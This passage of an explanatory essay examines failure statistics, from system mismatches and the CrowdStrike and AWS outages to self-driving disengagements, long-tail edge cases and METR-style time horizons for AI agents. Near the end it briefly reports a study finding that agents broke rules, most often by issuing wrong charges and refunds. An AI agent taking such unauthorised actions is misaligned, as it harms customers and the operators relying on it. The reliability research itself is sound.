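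About half of the 120 mismatches concerned data, and most of those involved names, formats or other descriptions of the data. Another 32% concerned configuration and monitoring. Three-quarters of the mismatches caused a crash or something similar, although all seven systems had extensive mechanisms for surviving faults. These copy data and restart failed parts, but they rarely protect interactions between systems.

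Existing tests rarely covered these interactions either. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests ran it with another system it depends on, and those tests used one specific version of that system, which might differ from the version a customer had installed. The researchers built a tool to test Spark with Hive, a database system, and found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which the developers acknowledged.

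### Requirements and self-driving test cars

Wrong requirements are harder to count because failure records usually describe what broke, and someone has to infer what the specification should have contained. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined software errors in two NASA spacecraft, including 87 safety-related errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, where "safety-related" meant that the effects could be significant or catastrophic. Engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, before launch, so they show what such testing can catch but do not count as field failures.

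Some requirements prove inadequate only in service. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes made to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after launch in response to anomalies in operation. Their sample can show how operation reveals missing requirements, but not what share of all anomalies missing requirements caused, because it leaves out anomalies that changed no requirement.

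Early tests of self-driving cars show how a classification can hide requirements altogether. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed reports that manufacturers had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between September 2014 and November 2016, 144 cars drove about 1.1 million miles in automated mode and recorded 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the test driver. A program assigned the most likely cause by comparing the wording of each report with a dictionary of phrases, which the researchers checked by hand.

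They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning (44% to perception and 20% to planning and control) and another 34% to the computing system, which covered sensors, networks and ordinary software crashes. The scheme had no category for mismatches, and its machine-learning category also included situations the designers had not provided for. That category would therefore include both a failure to recognise a vehicle ahead, which is a faulty implementation, and a failure at a kind of roadworks the designers had never considered, which is a missing requirement.

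The breakdown by cause also covers much less than the full set. It includes five manufacturers, but the researchers disregarded Tesla because 98% of its disengagements had no identifiable cause. The other four, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, reported 1,431 disengagements, about 27% of the total. Machine learning accounted for 88% of Delphi's disengagements and 3% of Volkswagen's, which could reflect different technology or just different ways of writing reports.

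These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Waymo (2019) reported that its average distance between disengagements in California rose from 5,595 miles in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018, and argued for judging progress by a wider set of measures. Disengagements were a loose indicator of failure, since test drivers often took over as a precaution and manufacturers interpreted the reporting rules differently. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, also identified several shortcomings in the rules.

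### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike left more than 8 million Windows computers restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was for Falcon, a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. It contained only rules for recognising suspicious activity, which Falcon compares with data from the computer, and no new program code.

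CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of input fields. In February 2024 the company had introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20.

| Part | Fields it worked with | What it did on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Rule definition | 21 | Allowed a rule to test the 21st field |
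| Validator, which checked new rules | 21 | Approved the rule |
| Falcon's data-collection code | 20 | Supplied 20 values |
| Interpreter, which applied the rules | 20 | Tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows |

The first two parts were consistent with each other, and so were the last two, but the first pair was inconsistent with the second. The interpreter also had an implementation fault, because it did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

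The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months because every earlier rule of this type had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the interpreter never had to read that field. All 12 fixed cases in the company's automated tests had the same wildcard. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) notes that the earlier rules had performed as expected in production. That record was no evidence about the 21st field, because none of those rules had used it.

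A single test with a specific value in that field, run through the real interpreter, would have crashed a test machine. CrowdStrike has since added such a test for every field of every rule type. It also checks the number of fields when it builds the software, and releases new rules to a small group of computers before the rest. A staged release would have made the outage much smaller, though it would not have removed the fault. Microsoft's certification process for Windows software could not have caught the problem, because it tested each version of Falcon with the rules that existed at the time.

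### The Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage that began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). It started with DynamoDB, a database service, where error rates were elevated for nearly three hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS blamed a latent defect in the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find a service's network address.

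Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025), an unsigned summary, describes two kinds of component in this automation. A DNS Planner drew up plans listing addresses, and several DNS Enactors independently put them into effect. Each Enactor checked that its plan was still current before applying it, and cleaned up outdated plans.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains how these two safeguards combined to cause the failure. One Enactor was running slowly, so its earlier check was out of date by the time it applied its plan. A second Enactor detected that an old plan was in use and deleted it, which also removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region. Other systems could then no longer find the database, although only its directory entry was at fault.

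Each Enactor followed its own rules, but the timing of their actions caused a mismatch. The check was valid only if nothing important changed before the Enactor acted on it, and the clean-up was safe only if no live service depended on an old plan. A suitable test would pause one Enactor after its check, let another apply a newer plan, then resume the first and run the clean-up. Such a test is practical in principle. Of the 51 timing-dependent failures that Yuan and colleagues found, 27 had a timing constraint involving an outside event that a tester could at least partly control. But someone would have had to think of this particular delay among many possible ones.

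The outage then spread to services that relied on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual servers. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, had connection errors until the afternoon, long after DynamoDB's errors subsided.

In *Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bug Analysis and Detection for Cloud Systems*, Dong, Hua and colleagues examined 48 cloud failures triggered by hardware that still worked but ran slowly. They found that such hardware makes timeouts and synchronisation vulnerable in the software above it. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) developed a method for detecting self-sustaining cascades, in which a fault reproduces itself as it passes from component to component. Neither study was designed to measure how common mismatches are among all failures.

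### Why the shares cannot be combined

The two outages would be hard to classify under the studies' rules. CrowdStrike attributed its outage to the mismatch, the unchecked read and the lack of a suitable test together, so it counts as both a mismatch and a faulty implementation. Gray might have recorded it as software or as maintenance, since it followed an update. Tang and colleagues would probably have excluded it because the parts belonged to one product rather than to independently maintained systems. They would probably have excluded the Amazon outage for the same reason, and the services that failed after DynamoDB would count as dependency failures. The 20% figure therefore omits many failures that an engineer would call integration problems.

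Selective reporting affects every count. Gray believed that operators were less likely to report failures they had caused. Yuan and colleagues left out problems that users raised only in discussion forums, where misconfigurations are more likely to appear, and they drew no conclusions about how common each type of fault is. Cloud providers tend to publish only their most severe incidents. AWS lists seven summaries from August 2019 to October 2025, but a company of its size probably had more than seven outages worth studying. If mismatches tend to cause larger outages than other faults, they will be overrepresented in published reports.

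A cause's share of failures can also change even if it produces the same number of failures each year. Suppose a system fails ten times a year, twice because of mismatches. If its engineers eliminate half of the other failures, the share due to mismatches rises from 20% to 33%, although mismatches still cause only two failures a year. This may partly explain why mismatches are prominent in cloud systems, whose operators have put great effort into surviving the failure of individual machines.

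None of the studies counted the integrations that worked. Spark connects to dozens of storage systems, and most of those connections may run for years without trouble. To estimate the chance that a new integration will fail, researchers would need to know how many integrations exist and how long each has operated. Gray could give an MTBF of 50 years for software because he knew how long Tandem's machines had run. Yuan's and Tang's teams sampled issue trackers and incident reports, which record failures but not operating time, so their percentages cannot be converted into failure rates.

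## Why does success in a demonstration not carry over to service?

A successful demonstration has no failures, but it usually provides very little operating time. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave an example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect, and he thought a product was very close. More than a decade later, he still thought self-driving was far from the point where people no longer need a driving licence.

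A passenger could not tell from one flawless one-hour ride whether a car had an MTBF of 100 hours or a million hours. A car with an MTBF of 100 hours has a 99% chance of completing the ride without failing, and a car with an MTBF of a million hours is almost certain to.

### Easy conditions

A longer demonstration gives a better estimate, but only for the conditions it includes. Suppose a system spends a share p₁ of its operating time in one kind of situation, where its failure rate is λ₁, a share p₂ in another, where its rate is λ₂, and so on. Its failure rate in service is

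λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

and its MTBF is 1/λ. Take a car that fails once per million hours in 99.9% of its driving and once per ten hours in the other 0.1%. The ordinary driving contributes 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one failure per million hours. The difficult driving contributes 0.001 × 0.1, or 100 failures per million hours. Together they give about 101 failures per million hours, which is an MTBF of about 9,900 hours.

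Engineers could test a car for years in the easy 99.9% of driving time and correctly measure an MTBF of a million hours, about a hundred times the MTBF in service. The difficult 0.1% is easy to miss, since it amounts to 22 minutes a year for someone who drives an hour a day. If engineers made the car ten times more reliable in ordinary driving, its overall MTBF would rise only to about 9,990 hours. Halving the failure rate in difficult situations would raise it to about 19,600 hours.

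The same arithmetic applies to a machine-learning model's accuracy. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split overall accuracy into accuracy in situations with enough training examples and accuracy in all other situations, each weighted by how often those situations occur. A model can therefore score well on a test but perform poorly in situations with too few training examples, if the test contains few of them. Benchmark scores for AI agents have the same weakness.

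Tests can underrepresent difficult conditions without developers intending it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a road-testing campaign can accumulate "easy" miles and leave out the risky parts of the operational design domain. Even a test that samples normal driving fairly will contain few difficult moments. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are harmless, so random testing may use nearly all its runs on them and record too few failures to estimate the probability of a crash.

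### Rare situations are numerous

Testing a system, fixing the faults that difficult situations expose and testing again may not work if there are many such situations. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this by comparing two cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, and the other can meet 100,000. Each car drives a billion test miles, and its engineers fix every kind of surprise it meets.

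| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear | Probably all, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

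The second car's surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution. Each kind is so rare that it probably won't occur in a billion miles, but there are so many kinds that together they cause most of the failures. The engineers have fixed about a thousand faults for a 1% improvement.

Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, so they don't show which car real ones resemble. A fleet's records can help settle that through Good-Turing estimation. If a sample contains n observations, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about f₁/n. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the example of a sample in which a tenth of the elements appear only once, which implies that about a tenth of the whole stream consists of elements missing from the sample. The method works because an observation is new compared with the rest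 of the sample exactly when its kind occurs once in the full sample, so the share of such observations estimates how often new kinds turn up.

The method gives very different results for Koopman's two cars, each of which has about 1,000 surprises on record. The car with 100 kinds of surprise has almost none that occurred only once, so nearly all its future surprises will be of kinds its engineers have already seen. The other car has about 990 kinds that occurred only once, so about 99% of its future surprises will be of new kinds.

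The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the sample, and it depends on how finely analysts divide situations into kinds. A cyclist in a raincoat and a cyclist in a T-shirt could count as one kind or two. Pal and colleagues did not test driving data, but they show the effect of finer divisions in data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. When they sorted the data by activity alone, there were 14 kinds of situation. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement produced 78, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in records of 275 hospital admissions, though in a sample that small, many diagnoses would have few examples anyway.

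An unfamiliar situation is also not always dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some cases absent from development are easy and that some familiar ones, such as a pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked van, remain hard. Estimating how often unseen situations will lead to failure therefore means multiplying their share by the failure rate within them, which nobody can measure in advance.

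Another approach is to calculate how much data it would take to make a catalogue of situations complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many packets a person must buy to get every card in a set. If a category makes up one in a million scenarios, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million scenarios. The same chance of seeing all of a thousand such categories requires about ten million. But the result covers only categories above a chosen frequency, and in a heavy tail most of the risk may come from rarer ones.

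Many of these situations look ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the fixed sign, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on, but it should wait for the road worker to turn the sign. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the right response depends on how they combine, and the number of combinations is enormous.

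Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, and says that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. No such mistake can then count against his view that edge cases are the core problem. But some failures occur in common situations. For example, Tech Brew (2026) reports that robotaxis still have trouble with school buses, which any company could have anticipated.

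Rare events also become more visible as a fleet grows. At the same failure rate per mile, a fleet that drives half a million miles a year will meet a once-in-100-million-mile event about once in 200 years, while one that drives 200 million miles a year will meet it twice a year. A large fleet can also cause more disruption when many of its cars fail at once. According to Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and held up traffic across the city. A few dozen stalled cars would have been a much smaller problem.

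### Why later fixes achieve less

Software engineers had found a similar pattern long before self-driving cars. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied customer-reported faults in IBM's mainframe software to help IBM decide whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He found that most of the benefit came from fixing a few faults that caused frequent failures, and that customers found these early. Most of the faults they found later caused failures very rarely. For these, a typical customer would do better to wait until the fault caused a failure before installing the fix, because the fix could introduce a new fault. Gray reported the same dilemma among Tandem's customers.

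Testing has diminishing returns because it tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability exp(−λt) of remaining undetected after t hours of testing. If engineers remove every fault that appears, the expected failure rate afterwards is the sum of λ·exp(−λt) over all the original faults. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 10 hours on average, another every 100 hours, another every 1,000 hours, and so on. After 1,000 hours of testing, the first two are almost certainly gone, the third has a 37% chance of remaining, and the program's MTBF is about 2,100 hours. After 10,000 hours of testing, the MTBF is about 21,000 hours.

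In this example the failure rate falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the total testing time. Adams's IBM data followed the same pattern. MTBF therefore grows only in proportion to t, so the second thousand hours of testing double it, but the tenth thousand raise it by only about 11%. Real progress may be slower, because the calculation assumes that every repair works and adds no new faults.

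Karpathy describes the same experience as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He says that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that Tesla gained two or three during his five years there. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so the same work prevents fewer failures each time. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 9.

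Karpathy's claim is more optimistic than the IBM pattern. If the failure rate falls as k/t, each extra nine requires about ten times as much operation as all the earlier testing. Both can be true if a developer can collect data ten times faster at each stage, or if Karpathy means the engineers' effort rather than the hours driven. He was recalling his time at Tesla and was unsure of the number of nines, so his claim is best treated as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

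The success rate a car needs depends on what counts as one attempt. Russell Ong, who leads product management at iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that carmakers had learned they needed a rate closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. That allows one failure in about 33,000 attempts. If an attempt is a trip, a commuter who makes two trips a day would see a failure about once in 45 years. If it is a second of driving, a failure would occur about every nine hours on the road.

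### The person who prevents the crash

Most demonstrations and nearly all early road tests have someone ready to take over, and that person may hide faults in the way Cook describes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimated the size of this effect for Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area.

The cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. They were involved in 20 contacts with other vehicles or people, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Whenever an operator had switched off the automated driving, the researchers also simulated what would have happened otherwise. They ran the same version of the car's software on the recorded sensor data and checked whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone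 else's. If it did, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time.

The simulations predicted 27 further contacts, which the operators had prevented. Counting these raises the total from 20 to 47 and shortens the average distance between contacts from about 310,000 miles to about 130,000. The effect is at least as large for serious events, as the number of contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles rises from three to eight.

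Schwall and colleagues counted disengagements for any reason, and more than 99.9% of them led to no contact in simulation. Operators prevented 27 contacts, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements.

The figure of 27 could be too high or too low. Other drivers might have avoided some of the simulated collisions, and a distracted driver could have turned a simulated near miss into a crash. Waymo also built the software, the simulator and the model of human reactions. Nearly all the contacts, including the eight most severe, involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else, so the number of contacts is not a count of software faults. In one simulated case, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the car braked from 44 to 31 mph but still hit the lorry.

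The driving conditions were also fairly easy. The roads had speed limits of 45 mph or less, and the cars did not run without a driver in heavy rain or dust storms. Waymo selected its operators for their good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. An ordinary owner supervising a car would probably prevent fewer crashes, so a supervised test record may also overstate how safe the car will be after it is sold.

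Rider-only miles, driven with no human driver or safety operator in the car, can still depend on people elsewhere. Karpathy suggests that robotaxi companies have moved people to where passengers cannot see them, though he admits he does not know how Waymo's system works. Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a combination of computer and human driver, because the cars send requests for help to remote assistants in confusing situations.

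Remote assistants can also cause failures. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 while the bus had its red lights and stop signs on. Three human drivers had also passed the bus. The remote assistant was asked whether it was a school bus with active signals, and Koopman attributes the incident to the assistant.

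### Can more data shorten the tail?

Developers have an answer to much of this. A human driver who learns from a mistake does not improve other drivers, but Schwall and colleagues note that a lesson from one automated car can permanently improve every car in the fleet. Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios for testing later software. A fleet ten times larger also collects experience ten times faster, which helps even if reliability grows only in proportion to total operation.

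Larger models may also help. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the past decade went into building basic perception and some common sense, which today's large models already provide. A car that understands why someone is waving at traffic would not need separate training for every way of waving. Karpathy replied that these models still make many mistakes and that he did not know how much they provide "for free".

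Whether more data can solve the problem depends on how well each fix carries over to situations the car has not encountered. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 100 families of 1,000, and fixing one member of a family fixes the rest. The car would encounter each family about ten times in a billion miles, so its engineers could deal with all of them, and the heavy tail would be no harder to handle than the short list.

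The Mobileye article *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that success in a demonstration will carry over to service. Its model is a simple neural network that learns from one example at a time. A rare situation with probability p appears about pT times in T examples, and each appearance moves the network towards the right answer. Common situations often have several acceptable answers, such as changing lanes or staying put, but each example records only one. This adds random noise that grows as the square root of T/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p√(Td), and the network can learn the rare situation reliably only when T is at least about 1/(d·p²), so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

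This result supports the claim that collecting more data at random has diminishing returns, but it does not settle whether a fix for one rare situation helps with others. The model allows the correct answer for each rare situation to be independent of the others, so learning one does not help predict another. Patel argues, however, that large models learn features that rare situations share. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

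They also accept that better-chosen data could help. On the same day, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presented the company's method for identifying rare failures and generating training data aimed at them, which avoids waiting for each situation to recur on the road. However, Mobileye has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors' approach is inefficient and that its own works.

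Even a known failure can be hard to fix. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to drive directly from examples, makes faulty behavior hard to correct, but he calls this speculation. If training can fail in a situation that engineers know about and can stage repeatedly, they have less reason to expect it to work in situations they have never seen.

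A fleet operator could test the optimistic view by recording, for each software version, the number of failures per million miles and the share that are of a new kind. New kinds of failure should become rarer per mile if fixes carry over to related situations. Otherwise, engineers will keep fixing individual failures while the failure rate barely changes, as happened with Koopman's second car.

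## Does mean time between failures describe AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in several steps. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. This share tends to fall as tasks get longer, much as a machine's chance of running without failure falls with time. If agents fail at a constant rate, the exponential formula for machine reliability should also predict their chance of completing a task of any length.

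### The half-life model

METR, a research non-profit, tests agents on software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used these tests to define a time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

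Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

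Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. If this model is right, current agents are poor at recovering from their earlier mistakes.

The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% horizon, T₅₀. The chance of completing a task of length t is

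S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

which is the exponential formula with an MTBF of T₅₀/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.8, the ratio is 0.223/0.693, so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99, it is 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent that completes half of all seven-hour tasks would therefore have a 99% success rate only on tasks of about six minutes.

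### The prediction and METR's measurements

METR's figures allow a direct test of the 32% prediction. Ord's essay gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives them for GPT-5.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by a constant failure rate | | | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 25% |
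| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 19% |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. The later results are much further away. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. METR's 95% confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. Even at the bottom of the interval, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be only 25%, although the 80% figure has its own error. The true ratio for Claude Mythos Preview could be well below 19%, because METR gave only a lower bound for its 50% horizon.

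All four ratios are below 32%, and Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. One likely reason, which Ord mentioned as a possibility in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 2 h 36 min, but its 80% horizon is only 38 minutes, a ratio of about 24%. The harder tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the success rate falls more slowly at long lengths because the agent still completes many of the easier tasks.

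The logistic curve METR fits to each agent's results can also lower the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail such tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio rose from roughly a tenth to more than a fifth.

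The task lengths are uncertain too. The note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to make 80% horizons too short and, for the most capable models, 50% horizons too long.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The low ratios could also mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull model, which engineers often use for parts that wear out. It replaces the exponential formula with exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines whether the failure rate falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1) over time. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

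Ord abandoned the constant rate because of these results. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that k is about 0.6 for most agents. With that value, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured ratios. The 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under a constant rate.

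The data barely constrain the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, compared with METR's 228 tasks of all lengths. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

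A fitted k below 1 also doesn't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as length increases, so the overall failure rate appears to decline. Tasks with a rising failure rate can produce the same curve.

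Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−2λt), which is also the chance of completing one task twice as long. The two chances remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the 50% horizon, and requiring four should divide it by four. The horizon would shrink by more than this if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and by less if it rises.

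Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. The evidence favoured a rising rate for the five most capable models on METR's original task suite. This result was weaker on the larger suite and disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

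A rising failure rate could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. METR's data cannot distinguish these possibilities, since each task has only one length. The analysis also depends on assumptions about the task mix that cannot be checked with these data. A better experiment would be to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

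Human time may not be a uniform measure of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An agent could therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant failure rate per human minute would not describe both ranges.

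### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite in January, it reported that 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, the data contain little information about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

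Small choices then have large effects on the estimate. METR calculated a 50% horizon of 11 h 59 min for Claude Opus 4.6, which fell to 7 h 11 min without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did especially well. METR had also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

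Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmark horizons. METR's suite consists mostly of well-specified software tasks, so an MTBF calculated from it applies to that operational profile.

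### Repeated trials and other measures of reliability

Two agents can have the same success rate but fail in different ways. One might fail randomly, with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Another might fail systematically, always completing the same 90% of tasks and never completing the rest.

Researchers distinguish such agents by running each task k times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. Over eight runs, the first agent has a pass@8 of nearly 100% but a pass^8 of only 43%, while the second scores 90% on both. Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

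*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. Six models came from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5), five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7) and four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash). GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

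| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, the mix and order of actions, and the resources used | Low consistency of outcomes; agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
| Robustness | Compared accuracy before and after tool faults, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions | Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but many were sensitive to rewording |
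| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared its answer with the outcome | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it did not get better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Used a language model to identify broken rules and grade the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

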